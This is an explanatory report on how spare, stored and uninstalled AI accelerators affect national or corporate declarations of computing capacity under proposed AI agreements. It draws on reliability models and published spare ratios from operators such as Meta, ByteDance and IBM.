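# Spare and stored AI chips in declarations of computing capacity

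## Spare chips and what a compute declaration counts

In a declaration of computing capacity, a state or company lists its AI chips or data centres, under an agreement or reporting rule. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Companies that run thousands of them usually have more than they are using. Chips fail, so operators keep replacements, and new chips often arrive before the building has electricity for them. How many of these extra chips appear in a declaration depends on what the agreement or rule requires the declarer to count.

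Suppose two states each report 100,000 running accelerators. Only the second has any in storage, 10,000 of them, some kept as replacements and some waiting for a new data hall. Both reports are accurate, but the second state could add a tenth to its capacity as soon as it had racks and power, and the first could not tell this from the report.

Proposals for AI treaties concentrate on chips because training a very capable model takes an enormous number of calculations. The amount of computation is a useful but rough guide to what a model can do, according to the *Summary* of verification work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Chips are also physical objects made in very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes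 almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory used with them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres. Over 80 per cent of data-centre electricity was then going to work other than AI, so a list of data centres would include many irrelevant buildings. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide such a site. They would still track data centres too, and they think this might be enough for domestic rules, where cheating is less of a worry.

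### Why training jobs need spares

Large training runs are unusually sensitive to the loss of a single part. Thousands of accelerators each process a share of the training data, then exchange the resulting corrections to the model before any of them starts the next step, so if one drops out, the others cannot continue. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an openly documented language model on 480 GPUs, where the whole job had to be restarted whenever one GPU failed.

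Interruptions become more frequent as a job uses more accelerators. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports one failure every 18 minutes for a job of that size at Meta. Recovery took up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 8 minutes, or 44 per cent of the time, for training.

Engineers limit the damage with checkpoints, saved copies of the model's state from which a job can resume, but a checkpoint does not replace the missing machine. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), which presents a simulator of cluster failures, gives the example of a job that slows down or stalls if it has fewer than 4,096 servers, the enclosures that hold accelerators. Its illustrative repair times are 30 minutes if software can fix the fault and three days if a technician has to. An operator who does not want to wait three days needs a spare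 server ready.

Two recent techniques reduce the training time lost to failures, with different implications for spares. Meta's method divides the job into replicas of several thousand GPUs each, so that a failure stops one replica while the others continue. Salpekar and colleagues found that this raised useful training time from 44 to 80 per cent. A job that can run with fewer GPUs needs a replacement less urgently, although it trains more slowly until one arrives. *PHOENIX* (2026) instead swaps a spare machine into the running job, so the spare must already be in place. The swap took under 40 seconds in tests on up to 512 GPUs.

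### Kinds of spare and stock

When a chip breaks, operators generally replace more than that one chip. Accelerators sit in servers, often eight to a server, and servers sit in racks. In newer designs, the server is a tray that slides into the rack. Removing a server or tray also takes its working accelerators out of service.

A hot spare is a powered, networked accelerator in the rack that the operator holds ready to replace a failed one. A warm standby is a hot spare that already belongs to a particular job and can join it without a full restart. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe a 4,096-server job that starts with 16 extra servers and can therefore lose 16 before the scheduler has to assign machines again. This saves time because, without reserved machines, Meta's system returned every GPU to the company's internal cloud and requested a new set, which took up to five minutes. *Robust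 LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that ByteDance also keeps warm standbys, accepting some idle GPUs in exchange for faster restarts.

A cold spare is a replacement that is kept unpowered and disconnected. It may be in a storeroom on site, in a warehouse or with a supplier. Uninstalled stock also consists of boxed accelerators and looks much the same from outside, but the operator bought it to add capacity. It often can't be installed until power is available. Vendor stock is whatever chip makers, server makers, distributors and repair depots hold. This includes cold spares that a supplier stores for a customer, so a declaration needs a rule on whether the owner or the holder reports them.

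The spare ratio is the number of spares divided by the total number of accelerators the operator holds for a cluster, including spares. The ratio excludes uninstalled stock.

Engineers use these words inconsistently. The "spare pool" in *AIReSim* consists of servers that run other work until the training job needs them, so any count of running chips would include them. The backup pool for *LLM360 K2* was a handful of servers kept apart from the training pool. A state that declared its "spares" without defining the term could mean either kind of server.

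### One accelerator from factory to disposal

An accelerator changes hands several times, and the company that owns it is often not the one that holds it. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips to Nvidia's order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales and ownership, notes that Nvidia then often sells them to a server manufacturer or a distributor rather than to the final customer. A server manufacturer that buys the chips owns and holds them while it builds the servers. Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, which orders them from TSMC.

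Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker buys a chip, before the chip reaches a data centre. Sales figures can therefore include some chips that server makers still hold. They exclude Nvidia's own undelivered inventory, as *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) says of its estimates. Those estimates also do not subtract chips that have failed or been retired.

Next the operator buys the server. It may go straight into a rack, or into a warehouse owned by the operator or a logistics firm, where it counts as uninstalled stock. In May 2025 CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, said installation took about three months; by late 2025 this was down to weeks.

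Once the accelerator is running, a third party is usually involved. Most developers of leading AI models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). For example, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its competitor xAI. In such cases, the owner and the user could both declare the same chips, or each could leave the declaration to the other. If the owner of the chips leases the building, the landlord could also be the one to declare them.

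When an accelerator fails, its server is removed from the job it was running. In the sequence that Pattabiraman and colleagues model, the server goes through automated tests and then to a technician, after which it returns to service or, after repeated failures, is retired. If on-site staff cannot repair the accelerator, the operator may send it to the manufacturer or a repair contractor. The operator may still own it while it is there, or the manufacturer may keep it and send a different unit in exchange. The repaired accelerator can then become another customer's spare.

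A retired chip may still work. Operators sometimes misidentify the faulty server, and an accelerator that is too unreliable for a job using 100,000 accelerators may be usable in a job using 50. The owner of a retired chip can resell it, strip it for parts or destroy it, but only destruction permanently takes it out of use.

Several authors want this whole path covered by a chip registry, which would record individual accelerators by serial number, owner and location. In one version, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald, holders must report possession, transfer and decommissioning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the last holder on record should be liable for a missing chip. That would settle who is responsible for a boxed chip in a depot, provided the depot had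 to sign for it.

### Four ways to count

A declaration could cover every chip, wherever it is and whatever its condition, or it could cover only installed chips. It could also cover only clusters above a certain size, or list facilities and their contents. A hypothetical fleet of 11,600 H100 accelerators shows how much the totals differ. Most of the accelerators are in one large data centre, and fifty university laboratories have ten each. Others are boxed in an operator's warehouse or unsold at a server maker.

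| Part of the fleet | In existence | Installed | In networked clusters of more than 16 | In declared data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in the data centre | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Hot spares in the same racks | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cold spares in the site storeroom | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| University laboratories | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold spares in the warehouse | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
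| Uninstalled stock in the warehouse | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vendor stock | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11,600** | **8,700** | **8,200** | **8,300** |

The data centre's operator has 600 spares among 8,600 accelerators, a spare ratio of 7 per cent. The largest group of chips that the three narrower rules leave out is the uninstalled stock, which is not spare. A rule that counted only running chips would give 8,500, because it would exclude the hot spares from the installed total.

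Small changes of wording can change these totals a lot. The facility count includes the storeroom only if inspectors inventory the whole building and not just the racks. It excludes the warehouse, which is not a data centre. The cluster count depends on whether the chips must be connected to each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, treats chips as a cluster even if they are only in the same place. On a plain reading, that adds the storeroom, the warehouse and the server maker's stock, which raises the total from 8,200 to 11,100 and leaves out only the laboratories.

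The gap between existing and installed chips is large in the real world too, though nobody has measured it directly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six. These delays are assumptions based on installation times at companies like CoreWeave. Most of the difference would be chips still being delivered or installed, rather than chips held in reserve.

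### H100-equivalents and coverage thresholds

Counting individual chips only works if everyone defines a chip the same way. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a figure of six million GPUs for shipments of the Blackwell generation. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, according to You and colleagues, so the usual count would be three million.

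Chips also differ greatly in speed, so most proposals convert them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Scher et al. set this at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. You et al. use the peak rate on 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 is twice as fast. The two methods agree for any chip that also doubles its speed at 8 bits, but a chip that is no faster at 8 bits scores half as much on the 8-bit measure. A treaty would therefore have to name the format.

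Converting to H100-equivalents matters for stored chips because they tend to be the newest models. Nvidia's older A100 is about 0.32 H100-equivalents. If the 8,000 running accelerators in the hypothetical fleet were A100s, they would provide about 2,500 H100-equivalents, and the 2,000 new H100s in the warehouse would add 2,000. The stored chips would then make up a fifth of the chips in those two groups but more than two-fifths of the capacity.

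A coverage threshold is the amount of capacity above which someone must declare a chip, a cluster or a facility. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 16 H100-equivalents, based on the training runs they want to prevent. Sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate they need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where the draft treaty begins to monitor training, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the treaty prohibits training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. The draft also sets a memory threshold, equal to the total memory of 16 H100s, to make it harder to train one model across many small undeclared groups of chips.

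Other proposals set the threshold much higher. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one begins regulating at 10¹⁷ operations per second and another at 10¹⁸, which is about 100 and 1,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit rate. A low threshold leaves less room for undeclared chips but is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

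All these conversions use a chip's rated speed rather than the work it is doing, so a boxed H100 counts as one full H100-equivalent under any rule that includes it.

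## Reliability models of how many spares a cluster needs

If an operator declares 5,000 stored accelerators as spares for a cluster of 100,000, outsiders can calculate whether the cluster is likely to need that many. The number needed depends mainly on how often accelerators fail and how long repairs take. If the declared reserve is much larger than those figures justify, the operator may have bought more spares than it needed or may be hiding capacity, and an inspector has reason to ask about the excess.

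### Replacing parts that are away for repair

A cold spare takes the place of an accelerator that has gone to a repair depot or back to the manufacturer. The average number away at any moment is

average number in repair = N × λ × T

where N is the number of accelerators in service, λ is the fraction that fail each year, and T is the repair time in years, counted until the operator has a working unit back in store.

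Suppose that about 9 per cent of 100,000 accelerators fail each year, or about 25 a day. If each takes 30 days to be repaired and returned, about 750 are away at any time. If each takes 90 days, about 2,240 are away.

A reserve of 750 would be too small about half the time, because the number of failures varies from month to month. If failures are independent of each other, the number of accelerators in repair follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. To have enough spares 99 per cent of the time, the operator adds 2.33 standard deviations to the average. The reserve is then roughly 800 accelerators for 30-day repairs and 2,350 for 90-day repairs, or spare ratios of 0.8 and 2.3 per cent. The 5,000 spares in the opening example would make sense only if repairs took more than six months.

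Small clusters need proportionally more spares because the number of accelerators in repair varies more relative to its average. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators has 7 or 8 in repair on average but needs 14 spares, or 1.4 per cent of the cluster, for the same 99 per cent chance of having enough. An inspector who applied one percentage to every site would be too strict with small operators or too lenient with large ones.

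### How often accelerators fail

The 9 per cent figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72. These 220 faults occurred over about 2,424 accelerator-years, a rate of 9.1 per cent a year.

The list gives the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1 per cent of the interruptions, but 148 is 35.3 per cent of 419. The mistake is probably in the percentage, because the counts add up to exactly 419 and the percentages to only about 95.

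Some of these faults did not need a new part. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a comparison of errors in A100s and H100s, found that a reset or reboot fixes errors in the GPU's system processor, and that the memory itself can often keep an error from spreading. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. In a later Meta run, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. If only half of the Llama 3 faults needed a replacement, the reserve for 30-day repairs would fall from about 800 to about 420.

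Correcting for other omissions would raise the rate. The Llama 3 list covers only faults that stopped that one job, so it leaves out accelerators that failed while idle or in earlier tests. Including the list's four smaller categories of GPU fault would also raise the total from 220 to 268 and the annual rate to 11 per cent.

The later run, on about 32,000 GPUs, was more reliable. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, against 3.8 for Llama 3. They credit earlier fixes for particular kinds of failure and a policy of quickly removing GPUs that malfunction. GPU and memory faults caused 205 of the 678 interruptions they list. With eight GPUs to a server, those faults amount to about 3.2 per cent of accelerators a year. Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections, and some of those devices were GPUs. If all of them were,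 the rate would be about 5 per cent.

| Failure rate used | Faults a year | Spares needed, 30-day repairs | Spares needed, 90-day repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later Meta run, GPU and memory faults | 3.2% | 300 | 850 |
| Llama 3, GPU and memory faults | 9.1% | 810 | 2,350 |
| Llama 3, all GPU categories | 11.1% | 980 | 2,850 |

The table is for 100,000 accelerators and includes the margin for chance.

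The lower rate does not necessarily apply to every newer cluster. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at that scale at 18 minutes. At that interval, each accelerator would cause interruptions almost three times as often as in the 32,000-GPU run. If GPU and memory faults made up the same share of interruptions, the annual rate would again be about 9 per cent. Nine per cent is therefore a reasonable figure for the largest clusters, though a generous one for a smaller cluster that has been running well.

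The formula counts individual parts, but a broken part usually takes working ones out of service too. If repairing an eight-GPU server takes three days, 25 faults a day keep about 75 servers, with 600 accelerators, out of use. To keep the cluster at full size, an operator needs another 600 accelerators as hot spares.

### Warm standbys at ByteDance

Cold spares restock a cluster over weeks, while warm standbys only have to last until the operator can prepare more machines. ByteRobust, the system that ByteDance uses to keep training jobs running, has a simple rule for how many to keep. As *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* explains, the operator estimates from past records the chance p that any one machine fails on a given day. If machines fail independently, the chance that exactly k out of n fail on the same day follows the binomial distribution:

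P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

ByteDance sets the number of standbys at the 99th percentile of this distribution, the smallest number that is enough on at least 99 days in 100. Each standby tests itself, loads the job's software and then sleeps at low power.

If a cluster has 1,250 machines with eight accelerators each, and each machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, an average of 1.25 machines fail per day. On 29 per cent of days no machine fails, on 36 per cent one fails, on 22 per cent two, on 9 per cent three and on 3 per cent four. Three spare machines are therefore enough on 96 per cent of days, and four are enough on 99 per cent. Four machines hold 32 accelerators, about 0.3 per cent of the cluster.

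ByteDance's results are similar. For jobs on 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 machines, the rule gave 2, 2, 3 and 4 standbys. A failure rate of about 0.12 per cent a day reproduces all four numbers. The number of standbys doubled as the job grew eightfold, so standbys fell from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent of the job's machine count. In tests on clusters of up to 16,384 GPUs, recovery was up to 10.9 times faster with warm standbys than with the alternatives.

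The number of spares needed depends heavily on the failure rate. At Llama 3's rate of 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, the 1,250-machine example would need ten standbys if every interruption took out a machine. Some operators also keep more spares than the rule suggests. The 63-server cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has three, while the rule would give one at ByteDance's failure rate.

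The full reserve is also larger than the four standbys, because the pool has to be refilled. If repairs take three days, 1.25 failures a day keep almost four more machines out of service, and their replacements must come from elsewhere in the company.

The rule's main weakness is that it assumes machines fail independently, and ByteDance's own practice departs from that assumption. When a job hangs and nobody can tell which machine caused it, ByteRobust removes a whole group of machines that work together. In a job on 9,600 GPUs that group has eight machines, of which typically one or two are faulty. In one case the system removed six, and it took several days of testing to find that two had defective GPUs. A failed network switch can disconnect 32 machines at once. ByteDance puts the chance of such extreme cases below 1 per cent and doesn't hold standbys for them. In such cases the job uses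 the available standbys and waits while the system prepares the rest.

### A simulated cluster of 4,096 servers

Equations like these need simplifying assumptions. AIReSim, a simulator by Pattabiraman and colleagues, instead models each failure in a cluster in turn. Its working pool contains the servers running the training job and idle servers ready to replace them. When the idle servers run out, the job takes servers from a spare pool, where they are doing other work. Moving a server takes 20 minutes by default, because its other job has to stop first.

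For their example job of 4,096 servers with 16 warm standbys, they tried working pools of 4,112, 4,128, 4,160 and 4,192 servers while varying the failure rates, repair times and other settings. The only settings that had much effect on total training time were how long the job takes to recover from a failure and how long it waits for a server from the spare pool. A few extra servers in the working pool helped slightly, but adding more brought little further gain.

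They conclude that the job needs no more than 32 additional servers, "for a total working pool size of 4160", but adding 32 servers to 4,096 gives 4,128. A pool of 4,160 would include 64 additional servers. The idle reserve is 0.8 per cent of the working pool if they meant 32 additional servers, or 1.5 per cent if they meant a pool of 4,160.

The repair formula helps somewhat in choosing between them. At the default settings, an automated repair takes two hours and about a fifth of servers then spend two days with a technician, so the average repair takes about 12 hours. Ordinary random failures would keep about 20 servers in repair at a time. The simulation also gives 15 per cent of servers a defect that makes them fail more often, which raises the number to about 35 at the start of the job, before repairs have removed most of the defects. Allowing for random variation, 64 extra servers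 would be enough from the start, and 32 would be enough later.

Both numbers come from inputs that Pattabiraman and colleagues describe as hypothetical and not based on observations of Meta's infrastructure. They call the failure rates consistent with Llama 3, but their default random rate is one failure per server every 100 days, whereas Llama 3's training had one interruption per server every 264 days. They also warn that their simulated system has plenty of redundancy and short repair times, and that the results may not hold for other systems.

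For a declaration, the spare pool may matter more than the dispute over 32 or 64, because it has 200 servers by default, several times the idle reserve. An operator that can interrupt other work can get through a week with many failures without keeping many machines idle. A large cloud company therefore needs a dedicated reserve less than a firm whose only cluster runs a single job.

### Racks that fail as a unit

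These estimates put reserves at between a fraction of 1 per cent and about 3 per cent. Newer hardware can require much more. Nvidia's recent systems link 72 GPUs in a rack so tightly that they can work almost as one large processor. Developers use these systems for tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across many GPUs. The GPUs need extremely fast connections because they must exchange partial results at every layer. A split across 64 GPUs normally needs all 64 to be working.

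One broken GPU can idle all the others in its group. If 0.1 per cent of GPUs are broken at random, the chance that a group of 8 contains at least one is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8 per cent. For a group of 64 it is 6.2 per cent. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University, simulated a 32,000-GPU cluster with Llama 3's failure rate and hardware repairs that took three or five days. For 81 per cent of the simulated time, more than 0.1 per cent of the GPUs were broken. With groups of 64, the job would need about 2,500 spare GPUs, or 7.6 per cent of those in use, to stay at full size throughout. Google's TPU clusters have a similar problem. When one chip fails, the system moves the job from that rack to another, according to *Morphlux* (2025).

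*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, by Meta engineers Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), compares keeping spares inside racks with keeping whole spare racks. It models a cluster of 73,728 GPUs in four zones. Each zone has 256 racks, and a spare rack can replace any other rack in its zone. A rack has 36 trays with two GPUs each. The model assumes that, on average, a tray fails once in 20,000 hours, a rack has a fault that disables all of it once in 10,000 hours, and a repair takes 24 hours.

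The model is a Markov chain that tracks how many units are working and the probability that a failure or repair will change that number. It first calculates how often a rack has too few working trays, and then how often a zone runs out of spare racks and the job has to stop. Finally, it adds the time lost to saving checkpoints, detecting faults and restarting.

A rough calculation shows why replacing whole racks takes so many spare GPUs. If each of the 36,864 trays fails once every 20,000 hours and takes 24 hours to repair, about 44 trays are broken at any moment. They hold 88 GPUs, only 0.12 per cent of the cluster. But they are usually in different racks, so about 43 racks with some 3,100 GPUs cannot run at full capacity. Faults that disable a whole rack add two or three more, bringing the average to 11 racks per zone. The model's recommended reserve of 8.6 per cent is 22 racks per zone,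 which leaves room for days with more failures than average.

The alternative is to leave some GPUs idle in every rack. If the job uses only 64 of the 72, a rack can lose four trays and still do its share of the work. Spare racks are then needed almost only for faults that disable an entire rack, and four per zone are enough. Quirk and colleagues compare both approaches for full racks and for racks divided into smaller blocks:

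| GPUs per block | Idle GPUs in each block | Spare blocks, share of all GPUs | Total idle | Useful output, in GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 59,821 |
| 72 | 8 | 1.4% | 12.5% | 61,134 |
| 36 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 56,110 |
| 36 | 4 | 1.0% | 12.1% | 57,330 |
| 18 | 0 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 49,912 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.9% | 12.0% | 50,307 |

Useful output is the number of GPUs multiplied by the share of time they spend on productive work and by two factors for speed, one for the hardware and one for how efficiently the model runs on blocks of that size. The best design has eight idle GPUs in each rack and 1.4 per cent in spare racks. In total it leaves 9,216 GPUs idle, almost half as many again as the 6,336 in the design with spare racks only, and still produces 2.2 per cent more. (The slides give 2.4 per cent, which doesn't match their own output figures.)

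The extra output comes from giving the working GPUs more power. A rack has a fixed power limit, so when eight GPUs are idle, the other 64 can use most of the power reserved for those eight, up to an eighth more each. Quirk and colleagues estimate that this extra power makes the hardware 3.4 per cent faster. Without that gain, the design with idle GPUs would produce the equivalent of about 59,100 GPUs, less than the simpler design. So reliability alone justifies idling 8.6 per cent of this cluster, and idling more is worthwhile only because of the power limit.

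Smaller blocks need fewer spares but run the model less efficiently. They can also strand some capacity, because a job may need the number of working blocks in a zone to be a multiple of a fixed group size. If a job could use racks only in groups of 16, a zone with 234 working racks could contribute 224, and the other ten would be idle without being spares. Halving the block size roughly halves the spare blocks, according to Quirk and colleagues, but stranding can cancel the entire saving. An inspector who saw ten unused racks would need to know how the job was arranged to tell whether they were spares.

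The best design also depends on the failure rate and repair time. Keeping idle GPUs in every rack works better when trays fail often and repairs are slow, while spare racks alone work better when trays are reliable and repairs are quick. Meta's figures favour spare racks alone if the gain from extra power is left out. Quirk and colleagues checked their equations against a simulator, and the two differed by less than 1 per cent in productive time. This is good evidence that they solved the model correctly, but it doesn't show whether the model's assumptions are right, because the simulator used the same ones.

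Better software could remove much of the need for spares. Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a group with broken GPUs continue with the ones that still work, on a smaller share of the training data. In a second simulation, with 32 GPUs to a rack and five-day repairs, a conventional job needed 90 spare racks to avoid ever pausing, while a job using their method needed 16. It needed none if the rack could also pass the broken GPUs' power to their neighbours, which requires wiring and cooling that can handle up to 30 per cent more power per GPU. Most of this evidence comes from a performance simulator, since the prototype ran on only 16 A100s. Still, the reserve an operator can justify for the same hardware could fall from 9 per cent to nothing, depending on the software it chooses.

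Almost all of these spares are hot, so even Meta's 12.5 per cent would appear in full in a declaration of installed chips. The hot spares also depend on a cold reserve, because Meta can repair a tray in 24 hours only if the fault clears without a new part or a replacement is close at hand. If every tray failure used up a replacement and the broken tray took 30 days to come back, an average of about 1,330 trays would be away at any time, holding 2,650 GPUs, or 3.6 per cent of the cluster. The true figure should be lower, because Meta's repair time includes faults that software fixes automatically as well as those that need a technician.

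### Correlated failures, supply delays and purchasing

Most of these calculations treat failures as independent and the failure rate as constant. Real hardware tends to fail more often when it is new or old, so a cluster in its first months may need more spares than one would calculate from its long-run average failure rate. *SPARe* (2026), which proposes a training method for more than 100,000 GPUs, assumes a constant rate in its theory, but its simulations use the more realistic Weibull distribution, which lets the rate change over time. Arfeen and colleagues cite a cluster of 16,000 A100s in which the failure rate varied sevenfold. When they tripled the Llama 3 failure rate in their own simulation, the peak number of GPUs broken at once doubled.

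Some failures affect so many machines that spares are no help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several power events that made an entire fleet unusable. Spare accelerators in the same building would have lost power too, and boxed ones elsewhere would have needed racks and a network. An operator could keep a second site for such emergencies, but that site would be a backup data centre rather than a stock of replacement parts, and an agreement could require the operator to declare it as such.

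Delays in supply are harder to judge because they can justify almost any reserve. The 30 and 90 days in the first example are assumptions, and the number of spares needed rises almost in proportion to them. If the manufacturer stopped repairing or replacing a model, a fleet of 100,000 with a 9 per cent failure rate would use up about 9,000 spares in a year. An operator who expects export controls, or who plans to run a chip for years after production ends, could defend a stock several times larger than normal repairs require. Whether the operator's fear of losing supply is reasonable depends on the supplier and cannot be judged from the cluster's failure records.

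The models also leave out much of what determines how many spares operators buy. Meta uses its model to design training clusters, including how many GPUs stand idle in the racks. The number of boxed trays a company orders can also depend on discounts, minimum orders, warranty terms and whether the supplier keeps a depot nearby. A company with good warranty cover might own hardly any cold spares, because the supplier holds them instead.

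## Spare levels reported by operators of real clusters

The few operators that publish figures mostly keep 2 to 10 per cent of their servers as hot spares. Recommendations based on models of clusters with ordinary eight-GPU servers are lower, from a fraction of 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Slow repairs and small clusters explain part of the difference. There is almost no public data on cold spares.

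### Published spare ratios

SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a tool for comparing the costs of rented clusters, gives the broadest figure. In 2026, leading cloud providers with experience of clusters of more than 4,000 GPUs shared by several customers told the chip research firm that they leave 2 to 6 per cent of their servers in a pool for hot swaps. In a cluster of 4,000 GPUs, that would be 80 to 240 GPUs. SemiAnalysis does not name the providers, so outsiders cannot check the range.

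The same tool includes a cost example with far fewer spares. In a cluster of 5,184 GPUs, idle spares take up 0.62 per cent of capacity, or 32 GPUs (four servers). The example uses the same percentage for all three classes of provider it compares, so the figure is probably a default setting rather than a measurement.

Small clusters that run one large job at a time tend to keep a larger share of their servers spare. The job that trained *LLM360 K2* used 60 servers and had four more as backups. The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* has 63 servers, with 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators in total, and runs its large jobs on 60 of the servers.

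Alibaba builds room for spares into its network. Zhai, Cao and colleagues, in *Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), describe a design that connects about 15,000 GPUs in 15 segments. Each segment has roughly 1,000 GPUs, enough to fill 128 servers, but the network diagram shows 136 servers per segment. The other eight appear to be backups.

IBM's reserve is the largest. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes Vela, a cluster with thousands of GPUs. IBM keeps about 10 per cent of its servers as a buffer so that a job can always restart with the same number of GPUs, and it refills the buffer by repairing servers or adding new ones.

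Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, has 448 A100s and 608 H100s. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed its error logs and then simulated a month-long training job on all 608 H100s. They projected that the job would need 31 extra GPUs to stay available 99.9 per cent of the time if a failed server took 2.2 hours to return, the measured average.

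| Cluster | Published | Kind of spare | Figure given | Spare ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, job on 1,024 servers | 2025 | Warm standbys | 4 servers | 0.4% | *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* |
| Cost example, 5,184 GPUs | 2026 | Idle spares, assumed | 0.62% of GPUs | 0.6% | SemiAnalysis |
| Cloud providers' large clusters | 2026 | Hot-swap pool | 2–6% of servers | 2–6% | SemiAnalysis |
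| B200 cluster, 504 GPUs | 2026 | Servers outside the main job | 3 of 63 servers | 4.8% | *From Detection to Recovery* |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 2025 | Extra GPUs, simulated | 31 on top of 608 | 4.9% | Cui and colleagues |
| Alibaba, one network segment | 2024 | Backup servers, by design | 8 of 136 servers | 5.9% | Zhai and colleagues |
| K2 training cluster | 2025 | Separate backup pool | 4 beside 60 servers | 6.3% | *LLM360 K2* |
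| IBM Vela | 2024 | Buffer pool | About 10% of servers | 10% | *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* |

The ratios count spares in the total, so K2's four backups are 6.3 per cent of 64 servers, not 6.7 per cent of 60. In clusters this small, one server is about 1.6 per cent of the total, so any comparison with a large cloud is rough.

The Delta figure needs the most caution. An earlier version of the study projected that operators would need 5 to 20 per cent more GPUs, or a quarter as many extra GPUs if each server were available 99.9 per cent of the time. The later version gives 5 per cent, or 2 per cent if recovery takes five minutes. The error logs cover two and a half years for the A100s but only 146 days for the H100s, which are the chips used in the simulated job.

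Even 5 per cent is probably too high for hardware faults alone. Cui and colleagues make what they call a conservative assumption, that every critical GPU error interrupts a server. Nearly all such errors on the H100s came from the memory management unit, and a bug in a user's program can cause them. The logs contain 1,737 of these errors and 24 memory errors that the hardware could not correct. The calculated availability implies that each server is interrupted about every 310 hours, which nearly matches the 307 hours between memory-management errors. If only the 24 memory errors needed a 2.2-hour repair, the repair formula would give one spare four-GPU server.

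### Why the figures differ

Repair time explains much of IBM's large buffer. Over two years, about 2 per cent of Vela's servers crashed each month on average, and 5 per cent did in the worst case. *ReviveMoE*, a Huawei paper (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cites this as a failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, which makes the worst case look like part of the normal range.

The main cause of the crashes was the board that holds a server's GPUs. The fast links between GPUs also failed, though less often. After either fault, IBM had to remove the whole server until it was fixed or replaced, "in most cases by the vendor". IBM gives no percentage. Its own staff replaced faulty memory modules, and those servers came back sooner.

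Suppose Vela had 250 servers and each server that crashed was out of service for a month. At the average crash rate, IBM would need 11 spares, or 4.4 per cent of the cluster, to have enough 99 per cent of the time. At the worst rate, it would need 21, or 8.4 per cent. So a 10 per cent buffer makes sense if IBM plans for bad months and slow repairs. At the average rate, the buffer would be about twice what the cluster needs.

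Some faults require a spare even though nothing has crashed. When a power component failed in one Vela server, the server reduced the power to its GPUs, which slowed a 768-GPU job almost threefold. Engineers had to check all 96 of the job's servers to find the faulty one. Other faults need no new part. The most common problem on Vela was a slow connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, and resetting the connection fixed at least 95 per cent of cases.

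ByteDance's four standbys only have to cover one day's failures, whereas K2's backups may have had to cover for broken servers until those returned to service. The K2 team had hardware problems almost every week. If each problem removed one server, four backups would be enough 99 per cent of the time, provided repairs took no more than about nine days.

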